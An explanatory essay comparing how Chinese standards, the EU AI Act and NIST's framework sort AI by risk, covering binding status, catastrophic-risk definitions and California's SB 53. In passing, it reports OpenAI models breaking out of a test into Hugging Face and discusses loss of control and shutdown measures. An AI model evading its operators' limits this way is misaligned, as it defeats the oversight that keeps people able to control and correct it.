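# How China grades AI risk, compared with the EU AI Act and the NIST framework

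## What it means to sort AI by risk, in Chinese and in English

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually start by sorting systems by how much harm they could do, then set rules to match. A spam filter and a program that helps run a power grid may use similar technology, but few lawmakers want to impose the same duties on both. China, the European Union and the United States all do some version of this sorting. Chinese rules sort AI by type of risk and then by severity. The EU's AI Act sets tiers of risk in law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, offers a voluntary method with no tiers, which organizations apply to their own systems.

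Chinese and American documents on AI risk list some of the same dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape human control. Whether this gives the two countries common ground depends on what each means by its terms and how binding each document is.

### Kind and level

In ordinary speech, a risk is a bad thing that might happen. Regulators need to compare risks, so they usually consider both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A draft Chinese standard of July 2026 grades AI applications on both, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. Different combinations of likelihood and severity can give the same expected toll. An event certain to kill one person and an event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million both have an expected toll of one death, but hardly anyone would regulate them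 alike.

Likelihood is also hard to estimate for AI. A company can count how often its hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, but any figure for the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened is a judgment, because there are no past cases to count. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, note that older definitions of risk centered on probability, while a widely accepted newer one refers only to an uncertain consequence for something people value.

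Courts have traditionally dealt with harm after it happens, by making whoever caused it pay. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that AI strains this liability model, and that lawmakers in both the United States and the EU have turned to risk regulation instead. Fry (2025) places the EU's act within a longer trend toward governing by risk. Sorting by risk is also practical, because a regulator who scrutinized every system equally would have little time for the dangerous ones. China Briefing counts more than 700 generative AI models registered with China's internet regulator by the end of 2025, and over 6,000 algorithm filings in all.

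The Chinese name for the practice is *fenlei fenji* (分类分级), which combines two operations. *Fenlei*, or classification, sorts things by kind, and *fenji*, or grading, ranks them by level. Weather warnings do both. A forecaster names the hazard, such as wind, flood or heat, so that households know what to prepare for, and then gives the warning a color, say from yellow up to red, to show how serious the danger is.

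A Chinese standard on AI security incidents, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarizes, classifies incidents by type and grades them by severity. The types are content problems, data problems and cyberattacks. The four severity levels depend on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. For example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is Level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is Level 2.

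English tends to blur the two operations. Lawyers say that the EU act "classifies" a system as high-risk, although that is a ranking and would be *fenji* in Chinese. Not every Chinese grade measures risk. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) explains that a 2026 guidance document grades consumer devices by how intelligent they are. A grade imposes no duties on its own, and it becomes a risk tier only when a law or a technical scheme attaches particular duties to it.

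### Anquan

Chinese titles also often use the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them. English speakers mostly use "safety" for preventing general harm and "security" where there is an adversary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference with aviation safety and airport security.

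English titles for the same Chinese document can translate *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a Chinese national standard under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). A translator's note explains that CSET mostly chose "safety" because the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems. The standard's own English title uses "security". *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) presents the July 2026 draft on grading as a "security" document, while English readers know China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in 2024, as a "safety" document. Both Chinese titles use *anquan*.

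The range of risks the word covers matters more than how it is translated. The standard that CSET translated mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed types of risk. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) notes that the Chinese lists include risks other countries also recognize, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, but interprets the standards as a whole as a response to leaders' worries about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The first version of the Governance Framework also covers "ideological security" (意识形态安全), as Alex Colville of the China Media Project reported when it came out. English readers may expect a text with "AI safety" on its cover to be about accidents or runaway machines,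 but the Chinese text can also cover political speech.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes, more harshly, that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Even readers who don't go that far can accept that policies described in the same English words may have different aims.

In English, too, technical and policy writers often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably or inconsistently, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). The paper's example is the International AI Safety Report, which counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. So English speakers have some of the same trouble with these terms that *anquan* causes, though *anquan* also has political content.

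### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage to society. The two dangers discussed most are AI helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot reliably stop or correct. Laws and frameworks define "catastrophic" differently.

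Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in China and the United States. They found concern in both countries about artificial general intelligence, "intelligence explosions" (AI rapidly improving AI) and systems that escape human control. Such statements are weak evidence of what a government will do, but similar concerns also appear in semi-official Chinese texts. The first version of the Governance Framework did not rule out AI that acquires resources by itself, reproduces and competes with humans for control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that version 2.0 proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

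In a passage that Sheehan and Singer quote, version 2.0 also applies "loss of control" to know-how about missiles and about nuclear, chemical and biological arms. The worry there is that extremists or terrorists will learn something dangerous from an AI system, which may be doing what its user asks. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese and American documents would therefore mix two different dangers.

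### Which Chinese documents bind

A warning in a Chinese document may or may not be legally binding. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws, which the national legislature or its Standing Committee passes, directly below the constitution. The regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next, followed by the rules of individual ministries and agencies. All three are binding, but a ministry rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of these, it cannot reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or expand the ministry's own powers. A ministry that wanted to ban all AI above a certain grade would therefore need a basis in a higher-ranking text.

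China classifies standards separately. The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) divides national standards into mandatory ones and recommended ones, which the state encourages companies to adopt. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard. Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* explains that the code GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a mandatory standard on labeling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025.

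Technical documents from the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, have even lower status. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes them as preparatory material for national standards, or as interim "quasi-standards" where no national standard exists.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Personal Information Protection Law |
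| Ministry rule | Ministries and agencies | Yes, within the limits of higher law | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorizes | Yes | Labeling of AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standardization authority | Not by itself | Basic requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Technical document | TC260 | No | AI Safety Governance Framework |

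The label "recommended" can mislead, because regulators often use these standards to decide whether a company has obeyed a binding law, according to China Briefing. For instance, the 2025 standard for generative AI services supports filing, the procedure by which a provider submits an algorithm or a generative AI service to the internet regulator. The Standardization Law also requires companies to announce which standards they follow, including recommended ones, and makes them civilly liable if their products don't meet the technical requirements they have announced. CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the generative AI standard while Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so fast.

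A technical document can also become a national standard. That same standard began as a TC260 technical document in February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May, and the final version took effect in November 2025. The technical document had required any third-party foundation model underlying a service to be registered with the authorities, but the May draft dropped this requirement after industry and experts objected, according to Geopolitechs. A technical document is a decent guide to where Chinese rules are heading, but companies can still get parts of it removed.

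Much of this comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It is both a state agency and a Communist Party office. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists it as the same body as the Party's Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, dates from 2002, according to UNIDIR's *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, an entry under the committee's older name. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China and works under the CAC's guidance. Officials write its standards with companies and researchers. The organizations that drafted the 2025 generative AI standard include Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, several leading universities and a research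 institute of the Ministry of Public Security. A TC260 text is therefore good evidence of what Chinese experts and companies can agree on with their regulator, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government has committed to do.

### Risk and threat

The argument that rivals can discuss risk more easily than threat draws on a distinction from international security studies. Scholars of the Copenhagen School use "securitization" for the process in which leaders win acceptance for exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Olaf Corry (2012) contrasts this with a process based on risk. He treats threats as direct causes of harm, which call for defense, and risks as conditions that make harm possible, which call for long-term, precautionary governance. Corry was writing about climate change, and he held that the politics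 of risk has dangers as well as advantages. Applied to AI, the argument is that a leader who calls the other country's AI a threat has named an enemy, whereas one who calls uncontrollable AI a risk has described a condition both countries share, and can ask for testing and emergency stops without accusing anyone.

Chinese diplomats do object to the language of threat. Zheng Zeguang, the ambassador to Britain, warned in 2025 that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security" at the expense of scientific cooperation, AI Safety in China reported. But a list of risks can also contain a complaint about an adversary. The China Media Project found that the first version of the Governance Framework listed the "malicious" blocking of the global AI supply chain by other states as a risk. Shared vocabulary also may not mean shared practice. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China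 Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared documents from the two countries and rated their overlap on risk assessments, which any grade depends on, as weak.

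## The EU AI Act: tiers fixed by law

EU lawmakers did most of the grading themselves. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. It binds companies in every member state, and foreign companies if they sell AI in the EU or organizations there use their systems' output. The act lists the practices it bans and the uses it treats as high-risk, so a company mostly finds its system's tier by looking up what the system is for.

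The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. It added a ban, narrowed one route into the high-risk tier and postponed the high-risk duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) merges the two texts and marks the changes.

### Finding a system's tier

The act puts most duties on providers, who develop AI systems and bring them to market, and some on deployers, who use them in their work. Both first have to check Article 5, the list of bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. Some bans have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's *Scope and objectives*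 gives the example of monitoring a pilot's fatigue.

The ninth ban covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems intended for this purpose and to any system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator built for general use can therefore fall in the top tier because of weak safeguards.

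If no ban applies, the company checks Article 6, which sets out two ways AI can qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, if EU safety law already requires third-party assessment of that product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The Omnibus narrowed this category by excluding AI that only adds convenience, improves performance or assists users, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens elevator waiting times would usually not be high-risk, but software that keeps the doors from closing on someone would be. The Omnibus also stopped most of the act from applying directly to machinery and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law.

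The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs. In Chinese terms, Annex III classifies uses by area but gives them all the same grade, so a tool that scores exams is in the same tier as one that assesses asylum claims.

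Article 6(3) lets a provider take its system out of the high-risk tier if the provider judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that profiles applicants cannot. The provider must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

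Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management system (Article 9), use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy and security (Articles 10 to 15). Before selling a system, they must show that it meets these requirements. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor; for the rest, providers do the check themselves. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs (Article 26).

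Article 50 adds transparency duties. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and target advertising at them must put up a notice. None of these duties apply to a spam filter, and the act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for such systems.

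For large companies, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these limits as €35 million or 7 percent for banned practices and €15 million or 3 percent for failing to mark AI output. The second set of limits also applies to breaches of the high-risk duties. In both sets, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for neglecting a high-risk duty. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, except for banned practices.

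| Tier | Where in the act | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Article 5 | Emotion recognition at work | Do not sell or use | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| High-risk product | Article 6(1), Annex I | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, check before sale | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk use | Article 6(2), Annex III | CV-sorting software | The same | €15 million or 3% |
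| Transparency | Article 50 | Customer service chatbot | Disclose AI, mark generated content | €15 million or 3% |
| Everything else | Article 95 | Spam filter | None specific to the tier | None |

### Three levels or four

The Commission draws the tiers as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The pyramid simplifies the Act. No article sets up a "limited-risk" tier, and the transparency duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. The shop's emotion-reading cameras, for example, fall under both Annex III and Article 50. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three levels, because legal scholars have argued that limited risk is not a distinct one. The articles are therefore a safer basis than the pyramid for comparing Chinese grades with the EU tiers.

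### General-purpose models

The pyramid also leaves out general-purpose AI models, which underlie most current AI products. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Risk levels* that the levels apply only to AI systems and that these models have their own requirements. A general-purpose model can do many tasks and go into many products, so its maker can't classify it by a single intended use. Article 53 requires providers of these models to document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

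Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. This is large-scale risk that comes from the most capable models, affects public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread through the products built on those models. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

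Because capabilities are hard to measure, the act also sets a threshold for training compute. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Running together, 10,000 chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would do that much arithmetic in less than 12 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

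Training compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities, so a more efficient developer could reach dangerous capabilities below the threshold. The act therefore lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and requires it to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

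Once a model counts as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to test it, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation means that a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

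The Code keeps weapons know-how and loss of control apart, whereas version 2.0 of China's Governance Framework uses "loss of control" for both.

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. Signatories define their own risk tiers for each of the four dangers, mainly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept. The legislature therefore fixed the tiers for CV-sorting software but let developers set the tiers for bioweapons risk, under the Commission's supervision.

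Competition may also loosen those tiers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses at a July 2026 meeting with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Under these clauses, a company could consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors had already done so. The AI Office answered that companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards.

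The act addresses catastrophic risk almost entirely through this track. If a chatbot could guide a user through making a nerve agent, the pyramid might require its provider only to disclose that it is AI, because "general assistant" is not a listed use. The pyramid does cover some large accidents, since Annex III includes safety components in power, water and road traffic systems. The act excludes systems built exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

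### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First eight bans; AI literacy duty | In force |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | In force |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties; Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | In force |
| December 2, 2026 | Ninth ban; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 | In force |
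| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 | To come |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses | Postponed from August 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 |

The high-risk tier, the longest and best-known part of the act, therefore does not yet apply. A company can sell CV-sorting software in December 2026 without meeting any high-risk requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the standards will set out how providers can comply. The AI literacy duty remains in a weaker form, which requires companies to support their staff's understanding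 of AI but not to guarantee any particular level.

A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the requirements for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

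The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections or a withdrawal from the market, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator on that day. Oversight so far has been weaker than these powers suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. National enforcement is further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance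 was.

### Risk without a calculation

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, the same two factors that China's July 2026 draft standard uses to set a grade. The act gives no method for combining them. In August 2026 Gasiola and colleagues found that neither the legislature nor the Commission had presented a method for calculating risk anywhere from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's more recent guidelines. The Commission also drafted guidelines in 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

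The probability of harm depends on what one counts. If a chatbot harms a user in one conversation out of a million, the risk per conversation looks negligible, but over ten million conversations a year it will harm about ten people. Probability also depends on the analyst's method, because counting only recorded cases puts the probability of an AI-assisted bioweapon at zero, while starting from a prior estimate puts it above zero.

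Severity has no natural unit, because the act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Courts sometimes put a price on a violated right, as when an EU court awarded a man €400 for an unlawful transfer of his personal data. But hardly anyone would price free expression or the rule of law in euros. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms from less to more severe instead.

The standard way to combine probability and severity is expected risk, which multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results: Σ P(E) × s(E), where E is a possible harm. Suppose system A has a 1 percent chance of a harm that scores 50 for severity, and system B is certain to cause a harm that scores 5. Their expected risks are 0.5 and 5, so B ranks as ten times riskier. A "severity-first" regulator who only examines harms that score above 20 would examine A and ignore B.

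Gasiola and colleagues argue that the act implicitly puts severity before probability. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in a given case. A low probability of harm matters mainly later, when a provider uses Article 6(3) to take a system out of the high-risk tier. This interpretation fits the act's lists well, but another scholar or court could read the act differently.

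The lack of a set method for measuring risk makes little difference to most companies, since they can look up their use in Annex III. It matters when someone has to judge a particular system or use, such as when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption or decides under Article 9 whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or when the Commission adds a use to the list. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation that gets their system a lower tier. For instance, a company that collects little data on harm will have little harm to report. The Code of Practice goes further than the act by having signatories estimate both the probability and severity of systemic risks, but they can express the result as a number, a matrix or a word such as "moderate".

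The EU Act therefore has no risk score to compare with a Chinese grade. The Chinese draft has assessors estimate a system's risk, while the EU mostly has them find its use on a list, so two assessors using different schemes could agree on every fact about a system and still place it at different levels. Readers can still compare the level each scheme assigns to the same system and what its maker then has to do.

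## The United States: NIST's method without tiers, and state laws on catastrophic risk

The US federal government has no general scheme for grading AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no tiers, though comparisons of national rules sometimes treat it as the American counterpart of the EU's tiers. It describes how an organization can find, compare and reduce the risks of its systems, and leaves the organization to decide how much risk is too much. The American laws that set numerical thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe are state laws.

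Some of the confusion may come from NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, which does have four tiers. Those tiers describe how thorough an organization's security practices are, not how dangerous its systems are.

### The four functions

NIST released its voluntary AI framework in January 2023 after public comment and workshops, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, and it continues throughout. The other three usually apply to a particular system. An organization maps where the system will be used and what could go wrong there, measures those risks, and manages them by deciding what to fix first and whether to go ahead. Each function has categories and subcategories of actions, but NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the actions are not a checklist and need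 not follow a set order.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk by probability and severity, as the EU act does, and gives no formula for combining them either.

Suppose a hospital wants software to sort patients' online messages by urgency, so that nurses read the most urgent ones first. To govern the project, the hospital puts a senior nurse in charge and sets its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will bear to reach its goals. It decides that the software must not miss urgent messages more often than the nurses do now. NIST suggests no figure for this tolerance, but tells organizations to follow existing laws and professional rules and, where none exist, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

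The hospital then maps who could be harmed, including patients who write in a second language and people who never touch the software, such as a child whose parent sends the message. The staff list three dangers: the software could rank an urgent message too low, leak medical records, or lead nurses to stop reading low-ranked messages.

The hospital measures the first danger by running the software on 1,000 old messages that turned out to be urgent. The nurses had missed 20 of them, and the software misses 12. But among the 100 messages from patients writing in a second language, the nurses missed only 2 and the software misses 8. NIST recommends comparing AI with human performance and warns that harms can affect groups differently. It also warns that results from controlled tests may not hold in real use.

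Finally, the hospital manages the risks. It ranks buried messages highest, because they are fairly likely and could lead to deaths. Messages in a second language now go straight to a nurse, and the hospital keeps counting misses after launch. It also documents the residual risk, which is what remains after these steps. Based on the test figures, the software would still miss 4 of the other 900 urgent messages.

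A second hospital with the same results might decide that it cannot tolerate any such errors by a machine and reject the software. Both hospitals would have followed the framework, because under it each hospital sets its own tolerance and acts on it.

NIST does give some advice on ranking risks. Systems trained on sensitive personal data, or whose outputs affect people, may deserve a higher initial priority than systems that only exchange non-sensitive data with other computers. The highest risks call for the most urgent and thorough work. If a risk can't be measured properly, that doesn't mean it is high or low.

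One passage in the NIST framework comes close to creating a prohibited tier. Under this passage, if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage the risks. But the passage doesn't define "catastrophic", the organization itself judges whether the condition applies, and NIST cannot penalize an organization that continues.

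### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The first is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", according to the contents list in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, which reprints the profile. The others are:

- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
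- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes trusting a system too much
- information integrity, which includes misinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- the value chain, meaning problems that come with other companies' data and components

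In China's terminology, the profile classifies risks but does not grade them. It lists copyright infringement alongside help with making a nerve agent, and its users have to decide which matters more.

The draft called the first category "CBRN Information", as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in its comments. Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* quotes the draft's description, which was about easier access to dangerous information. The final name also includes capabilities, so it covers a model that helps design a new pathogen as well as a model that repeats facts about a known pathogen.

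Loss of control is not among the twelve risks. NIST listed only those for which it saw evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

The profile also suggests hundreds of actions, arranged under the framework's four functions and their subcategories, and marks which of the twelve risks each action addresses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) points out that one action can apply to several risks. For example, under "govern", developers of highly capable models should plan how they will test for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. Another action lists factors to consider when an organization defines risk tiers for generative AI. NIST therefore does not object to tiers, but it leaves organizations to define their own.

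### What has changed since 2025

NIST wrote the profile under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, according to the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The framework did not depend on the order, because a 2020 act of Congress had required NIST to develop it. NIST's website still presents both the framework and the profile as voluntary guidance.

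In its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, according to the web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. NIST does not appear to have published the revision by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still in use. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

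The plan's instruction would not affect the CBRN category. But if NIST also applied the instruction to the profile, it would have to change the category on information integrity, and probably those on environmental impacts and bias. The Chinese and US governments are diverging on misinformation. China's standard on AI security incidents ranks some of it at the most serious level, while the White House wants the subject removed from NIST's framework.

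A separate center within NIST works on the most advanced models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to carry on the work of Biden's order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 that let the institute test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

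The center tests Chinese models. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists the center's tasks under the Action Plan, which include national security evaluations and research on whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, the center reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American ones and repeated more of the party's narratives. Any technical cooperation with China on AI testing would probably need the center's expertise, but Chinese officials may not see it as a neutral partner.

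The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that on September 29, 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though legal definitions stay the same for now. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but in current federal documents it can mean an ordinary chatbot, so readers comparing these documents with Chinese texts need to allow for the difference.

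CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA then published ten voluntary practices for developers in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits or human oversight their operator imposed. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models seems to fit this definition, which also covers incidents that hurt nobody outside the company. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking. It would therefore also exclude a model giving a terrorist weapons know-how on request, a danger that version 2.0 of China's Governance Framework places under "loss of control".

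The agencies tell developers to limit what agents can access, build ways to shut them down quickly, and notify the government after an incident. They also say each organization should set up its own system for scoring incidents by severity. They leave further work on severity scores for later, so even this newer document has no federal grades.

Other recent federal steps are also voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of safety commitments on September 29. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November. The report's future work includes clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong.

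Some guidance for particular industries does use tiers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI that includes illustrative risk tiers. The framework covers only banks and is not a general federal grade for AI.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California was the first state to define catastrophic risk from AI in a law on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Governor Newsom signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident:

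- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. California lists help with weapons separately from loss of control, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

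Summaries often shorten the first outcome to 50 deaths, as Mondaq does in a comparison table, but the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A chemical attack that put 51 people in the hospital would qualify even if nobody died. Harm spread over many events is harder to classify. If a model stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 200,000.

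The threshold seems to have come from negotiation more than from any theory of catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill, which a committee of the California Assembly analyzed, set it at 100 people. The law does not say how probable a catastrophe must be to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk, which leaves that question to judgment.

The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, so a model that repeats a public chemistry text creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and a fall in a company's share price.

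### Who has to do what

The California law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. The law places the heaviest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Unlike the European Commission, California officials cannot designate a model that is below the threshold. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates each year, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

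Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and these may have several tiers. So California, like the EU in its Code of Practice, lets developers define the tiers for the worst dangers. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments for models they use internally. Employees who assess these risks have whistleblower protection.

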